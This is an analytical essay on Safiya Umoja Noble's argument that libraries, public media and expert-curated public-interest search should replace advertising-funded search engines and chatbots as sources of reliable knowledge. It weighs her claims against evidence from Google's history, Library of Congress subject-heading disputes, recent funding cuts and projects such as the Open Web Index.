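# Safiya Umoja Noble on Libraries, Public Media and Public-Interest Search as Alternatives to Commercial Search and AI

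## Why Noble says a search engine is not a library

Safiya Umoja Noble is an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She argues that societies have handed the public job of helping people find reliable knowledge to companies that make their money from advertising. She would give that job to institutions that exist to serve the public rather than earn a profit, such as libraries, public broadcasters, schools and universities. She wants these institutions to receive public money, and she wants search engines curated by librarians and other experts, who are answerable to professional standards in how they select, describe and arrange material. Since 2023 she has extended the argument to chatbots, which run on large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

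Noble's argument rests on her account of commercial search, which is web search that companies run for profit and fund mainly through advertising. Her main example is Google. She already knew the advertising business, having spent twelve years in marketing, building brands and selling products to Black and Latino consumers, before she trained in library and information science. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble* (2021), a profile marking her fellowship, she earned a master's degree in 2009 and a doctorate in 2012, both at the University of Illinois. She now holds an endowed chair in the social sciences at UCLA and is best known for her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018).

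### How a search engine works

When someone types a query, a search engine looks through a stored copy of the web rather than the live web. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find, and other software builds an index of which words occur where. Google's founders, Brin and Page, described such a system in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), while they were graduate students at Stanford. Their prototype contained 24 million pages.

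The hard part is the order. A query may match thousands of pages, and people look at a handful. Brin and Page borrowed an idea from the study of academic citations and treated a link as a kind of vote. Their measure, PageRank, gives page A the score

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + ... + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a damping factor that they usually set at 0.85. A page with a score of 4 and two outgoing links therefore adds 0.85 × 4/2 = 1.7 to each page it points to. A page with a score of 1 and ten outgoing links adds 0.085. Brin and Page also counted the words of a link as a description of the page it led to, so a page can rank for a phrase its owner never used. (Pranksters later exploited this to make George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure".) Nothing in the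 formula checks whether a page is true. Noble makes much of this: a scholar's work goes through peer review before others cite it, whereas anyone can link to anything.

Google has since added many other signals and keeps its ranking formula secret. Organic results are those that its algorithm ranks without payment to Google. Site owners can try to move up in them through search engine optimization, which means rewriting pages and arranging links to improve a site's ranking, and they often pay specialists to do it.

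Advertisements are a separate product from the unpaid results. An advertiser chooses keywords, sets a daily budget and bids in an auction for a place on the results page, then pays Google for each click. In Pew Research Center surveys that Noble cites, 62% of search engine users did not know there was a difference between paid and unpaid results, and only 8% said they could always tell them apart.

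### The searches for "black girls"

In 2009 a friend, the media scholar André Brock, told Noble she should see what happened when she googled "black girls". She did, and got pornography, though she had typed neither "porn" nor "sex". In the fall of 2010 she tried the words again, looking for something that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The first hit was a site called HotBlackPussy.com. (The book is not consistent about the family visit; its first chapter puts it in the spring of 2011.)

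She then ran dozens of searches combining the US census's racial and ethnic categories with gender terms, as she explains in Social Science Space's interview *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024). She says Black, Latina and Asian girls appeared almost exclusively as pornography or sexual commodities. The page she documents most closely dates from September 18, 2011. In an excerpt from her book, published in Time, she counts "sugary" twice on that page, "hairy", "hot" and "porn star" once each, and one crude noun four times.

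A page like that is good evidence of what a searcher saw, and the first page is the right place to look. Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends search engines, cites a Cornell study in which the first result drew 42% of clicks and the second 8%. When the researchers swapped the two, the new first result still drew 34%, which suggests that much of the difference came from position alone.

A results page is poor evidence of why sites rank highly, though. Google's system is proprietary, so Noble could not see which links, clicks or optimizers had raised those sites in the rankings. She also did not draw a random sample of queries, so her searches can't show how often Google fails overall. She calls the searches illustrative, describes her method as close reading, and expected the results to be out of date by the time anyone read the book.

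Noble has a fairly good answer to the doubt that the results were peculiar to her. Her laptop was full of Black feminist texts and videos, and she had expected that history to change what Google showed her, but it did not.

### Is Google an advertising company?

Noble argues that a library exists to inform the public, while Google Search exists to sell advertising. She writes that "Google creates advertising algorithms, not information algorithms." She told Education Week (2018) that teachers would never send students to "a catalogue of advertisements" as a scholarly resource, yet regularly send them to the country's largest ad platform. Her contrast is about purpose, and she does not claim that libraries are blameless. Her book also cites research on how the Library of Congress subject headings and the Dewey Decimal System have demeaned women, Black people, Jews and others.

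This correctly describes who pays Google. But Noble often conflates selling advertisements with ranking organic results, and how Google ranks results does not follow from how it sells ads. She writes that results which do not look like advertising are "in fact influenced by the advertising algorithm". In the 2024 interview, she says that search engines favor the companies that pay them most through the ad system, and she treats buying keywords as part of search engine optimization.

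Noble's own example is evidence against this. In the Time excerpt she clicks on two links, the top result and the first advertisement in the sidebar, and she notes that the top result was unpaid. So pornography did not come first because someone paid Google to put it there. Perhaps porn sites linked heavily to one another, hired good optimizers, or got more clicks. If anyone paid for the ranking, the money went to the optimizers, who according to Noble often work against Google.

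Noble's first chapter relies on a 2010 report by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog for the stronger claim, that buying ads moves a site up the page. She also cites the report for a better-supported claim, that Google put its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, above those of rivals. In *Revisiting Search Bias at Google*, Benjamin Edelman observes that even his critic Joshua Wright agrees that Google shows many of its own results in prominent positions, though Wright adds that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, does so slightly more often. This is a commercial bias in organic results, but it is different from selling rank to advertisers.

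The strongest support for Noble's argument comes from Google's own founders. In an appendix to the 1998 paper, Brin and Page reported that their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers, and they expected advertising-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They worried less about engines openly selling rank, because OpenText had reportedly tried that and had not survived the uproar. They worried more that an engine could add a small factor to the scores of friendly companies and subtract one from competitors' scores, which hardly anyone would notice.

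Brin and Page also saw that a search engine can make money from ads when its results are bad. One major engine failed to return a large airline's homepage when they searched for the airline by name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that query. They called for a competitive search engine that would be transparent and "in the academic realm", which is close to what Noble now asks for.

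The people who gave this warning about incentives had not yet built the business it concerned. Economists have since modeled these incentives formally. Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) derive two biases in a model of a search engine, one in organic results and one in sponsored results, which operate separately but also interact. Advertising can therefore distort organic rankings even when no one pays for a place in them.

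None of this explains the "black girls" page very well. By the logic of the airline example, Google would have done better to rank the porn site low and make it pay for an ad, because a site that ranks first for free has no need to buy one.

Noble has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone tampering with the rankings. In the interview with Social Science Space, she distinguishes a search engine's users from its customers, the advertisers. The company builds its product for an imagined majority of users. A minority that finds the results degrading is too small to outweigh that majority and has too little money to outspend an industry. On this account, the company neglected those results because it had little to lose from them. This explanation fits the evidence much better than the claim that the rankings were corrupted. It also weakens the link to advertising, because a search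 engine funded by subscriptions or taxes would have the same problem if it ranked pages by popularity and nobody checked the results.

### Goldman's defense

In *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006), Goldman, like Noble, rejects the idea that search engines are neutral. He argues that search engines are media companies whose employees make editorial choices when they decide what to index and how to weigh it. But without these choices, he says, an engine would soon fill up with spam and fraud. He concludes that any usable engine is biased, and that the important question is what keeps the bias within bounds.

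Goldman argues that competition pushes search engines to provide good results. Searchers are impatient and can easily switch, so a company that serves poor results will lose people even if they never work out why the results are poor. He says regulators would have to impose their own view of what people ought to see, and he doubts they would judge relevance any better. In a 2011 blog post, *“Revisiting Search Engine Bias” Article Now Online*, he pointed to an experiment that changed only the top advertisement on a results page. Of the people who saw a relevant ad, 75% said they would use the engine again for a similar search, compared with 5% of those who saw a less relevant ad.

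That striking gap makes the general point plausible, but the point fails in the case Noble cares about. Goldman himself says that search engines tune their rankings to majority interests, and that searchers may never consider what they are not seeing. Competition hurts a company when it disappoints many people. People who typed "black girls" in search of pornography were not disappointed, and the parents and children who were disappointed made up a small share of Google's traffic.

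Google also faced limited competition. Noble puts its share of the search market at 66.2% in 2012, and Goldman conceded in the 2011 post that Google dominated and that the "one click away" argument only works if there is a competitor one click away. Burguet and colleagues add that habit, small switching costs and users' slowness to notice a decline in quality weaken competitive pressure.

Goldman's second answer was a prediction that personalized results would soon remove the worst of the problem, because each searcher would get a page suited to her own interests. Five years later, the results on Noble's laptop contradicted that prediction. One laptop is a small sample, but Noble also cites a 2011 study by Martin Feuz, Matthew Fuller and Felix Stalder, which she reads as showing that different users mostly saw similar results.

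### Why the results changed

By August 2012, Google had changed its results for "black girls", and pornography no longer led them. Noble had published an article on the subject in *Bitch*, a feminist magazine, about five months earlier, but she says in the Time excerpt that she cannot claim it had any definite influence.

On her website, in *Missed Connections*, Noble (2012) invited readers of the article to search for "Latinas" and "Asian women" as well. By her account, searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned pornography that August, so if the article led Google to change its results, it did so only for one query. A general update to the algorithm could have produced the same pattern by coincidence, so the article may not have caused the change.

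The advertisements were slower to improve than the rest of the page. About two years after the 2011 study, Noble told Craig Chamberlain, in *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*, that the ads beside a search for "black girls" were still pornographic. Google did not block explicit content from its ad system until 2014. Her criticism of the advertising business applies directly here, because Google sold this space.

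Other cases suggest that public or legal pressure can change search results. In June 2016 a Virginia teenager, Kabir Ali, posted a video showing that an image search for "three black teenagers" returned mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome portraits. The video went viral within 48 hours. Google called the results an anomaly beyond its control, but they then changed. Complaints without such publicity or legal backing could achieve much less. When Jewish groups objected to antisemitic sites in the results for "Jew", Google posted an explanation of how its rankings worked, and Noble still found such sites there in 2012. But in Germany and France, where the law forbids neo-Nazi material, researchers had found Google filtering it out as early as 2002.

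So Google could repair such failures, and the cases on record mostly show it acting when a law or a scandal gave it a reason. But the record favors failures that somebody publicized. If Google quietly fixed other queries, no one outside would know. Finding out whether it usually waits for outside pressure would require tracking many similar queries over several years, some notorious and some not, and comparing when each one changed. Noble's snapshots can't show that, but they do show that about three years passed between her first search and the repair, although anyone at Google could have found the page by typing two words.

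## The case for funding libraries and public media

Noble supports more regulation of technology companies, which is one remedy if Google fixes bad results mainly in response to laws or scandals. In the interview with Social Science Space, she compares these companies with carmakers and drug companies, which governments fine and which sometimes have to take products off the market. But she argues that Google would still be an advertising company even if it were well regulated, and that nobody is going to turn it into a consortium of libraries.

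So she also wants public money for alternatives. She made the case in 2018 to Dawson and McLeod, who interviewed her for the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Congress had just questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook, and she objected that Congress and the White House were meanwhile defunding education, public libraries, public media and public research. She took the subject up again in *The Loss Of Public Goods To Big Tech* (2020), an essay for the magazine Noema, written during the pandemic. Her argument has four premises:

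1. Democracy needs reliable information. Noble told Social Science Space that indexing "everything from propaganda to evidence-based research" together is unhealthy for democracy.
2. Advertising companies can't be expected to supply it. She told Dawson and McLeod that it is "disingenuous" to ask them to behave like public-interest portals, because nobody designed them for that.
3. Libraries, public media, schools and universities can supply it, because people there check material before passing it on. In a late 2025 episode of the podcast My Robot Teacher, she listed some of the checks: scholarly publishing houses, peer review, and librarians who look into whether a press is legitimate.
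4. These institutions are losing money and users, partly because of technology companies. In the Noema essay she writes that Big Tech is implicated in displacing newsrooms, libraries, schools and universities "by destabilizing funding through tax evasion".

She concludes that taxpayers should invest in public-interest alternatives, and that regulating the companies will not be enough without them.

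Hardly anyone disputes that a democracy needs reliable information, and people now look for it on search engines. Noble cites a Pew survey in which over 70% of people called search engines trustworthy, and she says voters use them as fact checkers. She told Digital Trends that people expect an answer in 0.3 seconds to questions "that have been debated for thousands of years".

The claim about advertising companies is less secure. Noble counts newsrooms among the institutions worth saving, yet most American newspapers long depended on advertising. They printed plenty of rubbish, but they also employed editors who could reject a false story. So advertising money does not by itself stop a company from supplying reliable information. Google Search lacks an editor who reads a page and vouches for it before the algorithm ranks it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the work that editors,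 reviewers and librarians do.

### What curation adds

Noble gives the example of a book about the Holocaust, which a library reader finds on the shelf among related works. Someone using a search engine may instead land on a site that denies the Holocaust happened, and may not recognize it as denial.

Several people have made decisions about a book before a reader finds it on that shelf. An editor accepted the manuscript, and if the publisher was a university press, other scholars reviewed it. A librarian chose to buy the book. A cataloger gave it a class number, which determines its place on the shelf, and one or more subject headings. These standard phrases bring together all the works on a topic, whatever words their titles use. A reader who picks up a poor book can compare it with its neighbors.

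Libraries can curate without hiding bad material. Research libraries collect Holocaust denial because historians study it, and the Library of Congress has a subject heading for such works, "Holocaust denial literature". Readers can therefore see from the catalog that a work is Holocaust denial, which denial sites try to hide.

The example compares a library at its best with a search engine at its worst. Noble concedes to Social Science Space that a very specific query will probably return something quite accurate. Broad queries are dangerous because the searcher sees whatever somebody has optimized for her to see. Curation is therefore most useful to a beginner who types two words into a search box, who is also the person least likely to go to a library.

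Cost is a further obstacle. Noble told Dawson and McLeod that much scholarly research sits behind paywalls, so the public can't get at it the way it can get at "any random thing that gets put on the internet". A denial site is free, while the journal article that refutes it may not be. She adds that work in small fields such as Black Studies can be hard even for scholars to find, because Google Scholar may not index the journals and some universities can't afford them. (One reader commented that Noble's own book is presumably behind a paywall of sorts, though libraries lend it free.)

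This weakens the premise that these institutions can supply the public with reliable information, because they often fail to deliver the information they produce. More funding would help in part by letting libraries buy more subscriptions, but much of the money would go to the few large publishers whose control of the field Noble complains about. She wants publishers and librarians to work beyond the paywall, which means someone other than subscribers has to pay for the editing.

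### Libraries are biased too

Noble supplies much of the evidence for the best-known objection to her argument. Her book criticizes "Yellow Peril" and "Jewish Question", two of the Library of Congress subject headings, which most American libraries use. She draws on the librarian Sanford Berman, who went through the headings in his book *Prejudices and Antipathies*. In its entry *Jewish Question*, Berman (1971) argued that the phrase seems bland and neutral but is the language "of the oppressor". He thought catalogers could reword many other bad headings, but he wanted this one deleted.

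Both headings appear in Tignor's *Critical Cataloging*, a visualization of the changes the Library made between 1971 and 2006 to headings Berman had criticized. So the Library corrected itself, but some corrections may have taken decades.

The dispute over the subject heading "Illegal aliens" shows how a correction works. In 2014 students at Dartmouth College, working with librarians there, asked the Library of Congress to replace it with "Undocumented immigrants". The Library refused in February 2015, partly because legal reference works used the old term. After the American Library Association backed the change, the Library announced in March 2016 that it would switch to "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". Republicans in the House of Representatives then tried to make it keep the old wording. The final law only required the Library to publish its procedure for changing headings,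 but the old heading stayed. In July 2020 a Library spokesman told American Libraries, the association's magazine, that the Library "must comply with the policies of Congress".

The Library finally adopted the subject headings "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" in November 2021. The American Library Association praised the decision in *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021). Some librarians thought the new wording still dehumanized people, and Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the change Orwellian.

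That took seven years, while Google took about three to fix its results for "black girls". The Library does worse than Google if they are judged by how quickly they correct offensive results.

Anyone could challenge a Library of Congress subject heading. They could see the heading, find the office responsible for it, submit a proposal and read the reasons for a refusal. More than forty libraries and library systems changed their own catalogs without waiting for the Library to act. Once it did, the correction also reached older records. *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"*, from the Federal Depository Library Program, shows a report on COVID-19 in immigration detention moving from "Alien detention centers" to "Noncitizen detention centers". People who disliked Google's results could complain, but they couldn't read the rule that produced those results or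 run a corrected copy of it.

Noble told My Robot Teacher that if she could rewrite parts of her book, she would say much more plainly that "we cannot de-bias technology". People make these systems, so the systems always favor something, and she is interested in what they favor. She wants them to favor civil rights, human rights and fairness.

This rebuts the objection that libraries are no better than search engines because they are biased too. But it makes the choice of direction a political question, which Cruz and the Dartmouth students would answer differently. Open rules matter because two sides that will never agree on the right heading can still agree on how to propose one, who decides and how long everyone has to comment. A library is better than a search engine in this respect only as long as it follows those rules.

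### Who took the money?

Noble blames technology companies for the decline of public institutions, arguing that they don't pay enough tax and that they take over the institutions' work.

The tax argument is weaker than it looks. "Tax evasion" is a crime, but moving profits offshore, which Noble described to My Robot Teacher, is often legal. Companies also don't decide how their taxes are spent. American public libraries get most of their money from local governments, which rely heavily on property taxes, so a technology company's offshore profits have little effect on a town library's opening hours. The argument fits California's public universities better because they depend on the state budget, and Noble's complaint there is that the state has gained so little from having the world's richest industry.

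The evidence for displacement is stronger, especially for newspapers. The Pew Research Center estimates that newspaper advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to under $10 billion in 2020. Much of that money went to online platforms, and a good deal went to classified-ad sites such as Craigslist. The Washington Monthly also traces journalism's business troubles to monopolies, and argues that courts once read the First Amendment as requiring the government to protect the press from them. If that is right, breaking up the monopolies might help newsrooms more than a subsidy.

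Libraries helped commercial search engines displace them. Noble recalls on My Robot Teacher that when she was in graduate school, academic libraries were replacing their detailed search pages with a single search box like Google's and working with Google to digitize books.

Politicians made the largest recent funding cuts in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the main federal agency that makes grants to libraries, to shrink to the minimum the law requires. The institute put its staff on leave and cancelled grants. A group of states sued, a federal judge ruled in November that the dismantling was unlawful, and the institute restored the grants in December. Congress then funded the institute for 2026.

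In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money on to local radio and television stations, to stop funding the national broadcasters NPR and PBS, whose coverage he called biased. In July Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation for 2026 and 2027. The corporation began to wind down in August, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

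A shortage of tax revenue does not explain this. The corporation had been due to receive a little over half a billion dollars a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $1.79 trillion for those departments and related agencies in 2027. The corporation's yearly grant would be about 0.03% of that.

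Technology companies account for much of what happened to newspapers but rather little of what happened to federal support for libraries and broadcasting. There is no good estimate of how the blame divides between companies and legislatures across all these institutions, but Noble's conclusion doesn't depend on one. If libraries do useful work and are short of money, the case for funding them is the same whoever caused the shortage, and blame matters only for deciding who should pay.

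### Public money and political control

The funding cuts of 2025 bear out Noble's 2018 warning that politicians were depriving alternatives to commercial platforms of money. They also weaken the case for her remedy, public funding, because it depends on the politicians who made the cuts.

The courts offered some protection. Lieberman (2026) reports similar rulings about cancelled teacher-training grants and withheld money for education research in *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*. In these cases judges held the president to spending Congress had approved, but they could not have made Congress keep funding public broadcasting.

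Government control can also extend to curation. In February 2025, after Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico and Mount Denali, the Library of Congress proposed 45 matching revisions to its subject headings. The usual comment period is three weeks, but the Library announced the proposals on the morning of February 18 and closed comments the same day, the cataloger Violet Fox wrote on ACRLog, a blog by academic librarians. In a letter that Stephen's Lighthouse reprinted, a committee of the American Library Association objected that the changes rested on "political concerns" and not on the names that published works use. The Library adopted the changes in March. Two months later, Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden.

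On August 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". Fox (2026) recounts in *Library of Congress* that the Library scheduled the new heading on September 3 and approved it on September 11. The Library stated in its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* that it was publishing the proposal "without comment period". By contrast, it kept comments open until March 23, 2026, on its *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)*, which includes a proposal from outside the Library to replace "African American History Month" with "Black History Month".

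The Library's general rule is to follow the US Board on Geographic Names, and Fox accepts that it was no surprise when it did so in 2025. But the Library also instructs catalogers in its manual to consult other authorities, and it departs from the board's usage elsewhere, for instance by using "Great Britain" where the board has "United Kingdom". Fox suspects the Library feared retribution. She had no evidence in 2025 that anyone ordered it to act, and it may have chosen to avoid trouble. Either way, the Library dropped the open procedure that makes its biases easier to contest than Google's.

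Private ownership was no protection either. On August 29, two days after the order and before the Library had proposed anything, Google announced on its blog how Google Maps would show the new name.

Other libraries could refuse the change, and some did. Librarianship.ca, in *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" to Canadian Subject Headings* (2026), reports that Canada's national library created its own heading in September and told its staff to stop using the American one. The librarian who runs the Online Books Page, a free catalog of books on the web, wrote on Everybody's Libraries that he would keep "Lake Ontario" because readers search for that name and the change insults Canadians. His software can translate between his headings and the Library's. But many libraries import their records automatically, so they get the Library's wording unless someone intervenes.

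Funding could also be made harder to cancel. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Case for Digital Public Infrastructure* discusses taxes on advertising revenue and an endowment for public-interest media. An organization with its own endowment doesn't have to please anyone to get next year's money. Congress tried a weaker safeguard for public broadcasting, approving money two years ahead to limit political interference, but then took back what it had approved. Local funding has held up better, because a president can't cancel thousands of town and county library budgets. Local politicians also interfere, as the fights over removing books from school libraries show, but one school board's decision doesn't bind other towns.

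## What public-interest search would be

Noble wants search engines curated by experts, which she calls public-interest search. Unlike most of the institutions she wants taxpayers to fund, these do not exist, at least in the form she has in mind. Her descriptions of them have changed since 2018.

### What Noble has proposed

In her 2018 book, Noble called for public search engines that would work with journalists and librarians. She also sketched an interface, the Imagine Engine, as part of "a project I am attempting to build". She wrote the epilogue after Donald Trump first won the presidency, when the agencies that might have paid for the research faced closure. In it, she admitted that noncommercial search "may not be viable at all" in that climate.

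That July she told Dawson and McLeod that she had been looking for money and talking with university librarians and the Library of Congress. In August 2020, in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *03 Safiya Noble, UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry*, she told Ethan Zuckerman that she would love to see universities and public libraries have a large, visible space on the web where librarians help people find their way. She also wondered whether a "slow tech" movement might arise in response to social media, as slow food did in response to industrial food.

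By 2021 she was applying the comparison to search. In NPR Illinois' *Search Engines Like Google Are Powered By Racist, Misogynist Algorithms*, she says that search engines are good at telling people when a coffee shop closes and bad at complex questions about people and history. For some queries she would accept a slower answer. A delay only helps if someone uses the time to work on the answer, which librarians already do. The Library of Congress takes questions through a web form called Ask a Librarian, and a person usually answers within about five business days.

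In January 2024, Noble told Social Science Space that she wanted many search engines, each for a different purpose. People would use Google to shop, and engines run by librarians, scholars and teachers when they needed an answer they could trust.

In late 2025 Noble described public-interest search to My Robot Teacher as "an extraordinary project for librarians", but she spent more time discussing who might build such things. She and a colleague at UCLA's law school had surveyed undergraduates about public-interest technology, or technical work for organizations such as nonprofits, governments and schools. The students were keen but couldn't find courses or degrees leading to this work, and they didn't want to earn a tenth of what Meta pays. Noble wants every campus to have a center for public-interest technology. She also expects some graduates to join profitable companies, so not everything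 she now hopes for is noncommercial.

No search engine seems to have come from these proposals. Noble has described two quite different designs, so it would matter which one somebody built. The Imagine Engine would show people the whole web and label it, while a curated engine would leave most of the web out.

### The Imagine Engine

The Imagine Engine would show search results as a field of color, something like the color picker in a drawing program, instead of Google's list. Red would stand for pornography, green for business and orange for entertainment. A parent who typed "black girls", the query that returned pornography to Noble, could see the red area, click on a different color and go deeper into that one. Noble also wants the shades to show people where news borders on entertainment, or journalism on scholarship. A DataIQ review of the book says users could also block racist, sexist,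 homophobic or pornographic results altogether.

People tend to take the first result in a ranked list for the best one, but the Imagine Engine has no first result. A search for "black girls" would still turn up pornography, alongside several other kinds of page that use those words. Bohyun Kim, a librarian at the University of Michigan, likes the sketch for this reason. In *Whither Library Discovery?* (*Online Searcher*, 2022), Kim calls it a good starting point for library search pages that would prompt readers to think about how the results were selected.

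Some of this existed in 2011. Noble used Google's default "moderate" filter, which blocked explicit images but not explicit web pages, though a stricter setting was available. Library catalogs also let readers narrow their results by format or subject. Noble's proposal differs in that searchers would see the sorting without asking for it.

She doesn't say who would assign the colors. Site owners are a poor choice. Search engines used to rely on keywords that owners attached to their own pages, but stopped because so many owners lied.

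Librarians would be more honest, but the web is very large. OpenWebSearch.EU (2026), the consortium behind the EU-funded Open Web Index, reports crawling about 39 billion URLs on 28 million hosts (roughly, websites), which is only part of the web. Labeling every one of those URLs at one minute each would take about 360,000 people a full year. Labeling whole sites at ten minutes each would take about 2,600 people a full year, which a rich country could afford, but a single label is useless for a site like YouTube or Reddit. Volunteers tried something similar with DMOZ, a hand-edited web directory. It listed about 3.9 million sites when AOL closed it in 2017, after some 90,000 editors had worked on it over nearly 19 years.

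That leaves software, and current language models could probably sort pages by type quite well. At 99% accuracy they would still mislabel 390 million of those URLs, but a searcher would see only about one wrong color in a hundred, which is far better than the page Noble saw in 2011. However, the errors may not fall evenly. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by other people. A filter with that flaw would hide some of Black women's own writing from someone who had searched for "black girls" and blocked offensive results.

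A page that fits two categories could get a shade between two colors. That works for display but not for blocking, because the engine has to either show a page or hide it. Noble's article in Time quotes the obscene results she found, so a crude filter might misclassify it as pornography. The same filter might misclassify a civil rights group's page as racist because it quotes racists to expose them. Somebody has to write the rule for such pages, and the dispute over "Illegal aliens" shows that people can argue for a long time over even a two-word term.

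The Imagine Engine wouldn't get rid of ranking either. Millions of pages may match a query, and a screen has room for perhaps a hundred dots, so the engine would still have to choose which green pages to show first. The owners of those pages would still hire search optimizers.

### The Dylann Roof case

Noble's most serious argument for noncommercial portals concerns Dylann Roof, a 21-year-old white supremacist who killed nine Black worshipers at Emanuel African Methodist Episcopal Church in Charleston, South Carolina, on June 17, 2015. According to a manifesto attributed to him, his views stemmed from the case of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom George Zimmerman shot dead in 2012. He says he looked Martin up, decided Zimmerman was in the right, and then typed "black on White crime" into Google. The first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist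 group that presented itself as a conservative news outlet.

That August, Noble ran a nearly identical search in Los Angeles, signed out of her accounts, and compared her results with another researcher's in Madison, Wisconsin. White nationalist sites dominated the results. She found no FBI statistics, which would have shown that other white people commit most violence against white people. In the FBI's 2014 figures for killings with one victim and one offender, white offenders killed about 82% of white victims.

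She cautions that a "straight line cannot be drawn between search results and murder," and writes that she can "only hope" that a better education would have changed Roof's choices. She implies a stronger link in her retelling to NPR Illinois, where Roof searches for who Martin and Zimmerman were and "very quickly" falls down a rabbit hole of white supremacist sites. According to the manifesto, Roof had already taken Zimmerman's side by the time he made the search that led him to those sites, and that search was about Black people attacking white people.

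The manifesto also contains an awkward detail for Noble. Roof says he formed his opinion of the Martin case by reading Wikipedia, which is noncommercial, carries no ads and has editors. A good source didn't protect him from a bad conclusion. (All of this is Roof's own account, and a murderer has reasons to present himself as someone who merely followed the evidence.)

Advertising doesn't explain the results very well either. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd use the term "data void" for a query that few reliable pages match, so that whoever writes pages for it can take the top places. "Black on white crime" was largely a racist talking point, so racists had written most of the pages that used the phrase. A tax-funded engine that matched words and counted links could have returned the same sites. Noble found 579 websites linking to the Council's site, some of them prominent, and the original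 PageRank formula counts a critic's link as much as an admirer's.

The Imagine Engine might have failed Roof too, because the Council's site looked like news, and software that sorted pages by type could have given it the color for news. He needed a search engine where someone had checked who ran the site or had put the FBI's figures next to it.

### Which part of the proposal does the work?

Noble usually proposes a search engine that is taxpayer-funded, nonprofit, free of advertising and curated by experts. Existing systems combine these properties in different ways.

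The Open Web Index automatically collects web pages that others can use to build search engines. Donations pay for most of Wikipedia, and volunteers write and edit it. Many public libraries rent their catalog software from companies such as Ex Libris, which belongs to the data company Clarivate. Kagi, a search company funded by subscriptions, lets users limit a search to chosen kinds of source, such as academic ones. Noble's book also discusses tools for particular communities, including Blackbird, a 2008 web browser based on Firefox that favored material of interest to African Americans.

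| System | Publicly funded | Noncommercial | Free of ads | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Web Index | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wikipedia | No, mostly donations | Yes | Yes | Yes, by volunteers |
| Public library catalog from a vendor | Yes | The library is, the vendor isn't | Yes | Yes, though the vendor's software ranks results |
| Kagi | No, subscriptions | No | Yes | Partly |
| Blackbird | No | No | No | Partly |

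The library catalog comes close to having all four, but it covers only what the library holds, not the web. Blinde Kuh, a German web search engine for children that went online in 1997, fits better. It is noncommercial and free of ads, its editors choose the pages, and the federal family ministry has supported it with public money. It is tiny compared with Google, and adults often choose it for the children who use it.

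In the Roof case, curation is the property that matters. The other three properties affect whether anyone can pay for curation and whether the curators have a reason to cheat. Wikipedia runs without taxes and Kagi without ads, so public funding is one of several ways to pay for honest curation. With public funding, people who can't afford a subscription can still search.

### What it would take to build one

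The Open Web Index shows how much a small public budget can buy. According to OpenWebSearch.EU's *42 months in the making*, 14 European organizations in seven countries worked on the project from September 2022 until it ended on February 28, 2026, and they are continuing under a new name. RWTH Aachen (2025) puts the EU's contribution at €8.5 million. The finished index takes up 45 tebibytes and covers 185 languages.

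The European index is still small and slow by Google's standards. A Google executive testified in the company's antitrust trial that its index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, ten times the number of URLs the Europeans crawled. CERN, the physics laboratory that built much of the crawling system, says the system handles about 9 million URLs an hour. At that rate, crawling 39 billion URLs once takes six months, which is fast enough for encyclopedia articles but too slow for news. In *Building an Open Index of the Web on HPC Infrastructure*, the project's coordinator, Granitzer (2026), compares web search to satellite navigation as critical infrastructure. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, for over €10 billion, more than a thousand times the index's grant.

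An index also needs search engines built on it before people can search it. *Open, to What End?* (2026) examines open search using the capability approach, which judges a resource by what people can do with it. By that standard, the small engines built on the index may matter more than its size. OpenWebSearch.EU's *OWS.EU Partner in Focus* (2026) describes one called Nooon, which searches 2.59 million documents for knowledge about disability. *The WebKurator.de Platform* (2026) presents a system for curating the web by region and topic, funded by the EU and Germany's agriculture ministry. Both projects are close to what Noble asked for in 2024.

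Such engines avoid the Imagine Engine's sorting problem by covering less, and sometimes they will have no answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) studies a trade-off between coverage and trust, using a public information service about Europe run by the University of Iceland. In curated mode, the system may draw only on the service's own articles and is instructed to say so when those articles don't contain enough information. In the other mode, it can search the web.

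More money doesn't guarantee a better result. In 2005, France and Germany announced Quaero, which the press took for a European rival to Google. The partners disagreed about what to build, and Germany left at the end of 2006 to run its own program. The European Commission approved €99 million in French state aid in 2008, more than eleven times what the Open Web Index later got from the EU. When Quaero ended in 2013, it had produced research on searching images, sound and video, but no search engine that the public used.

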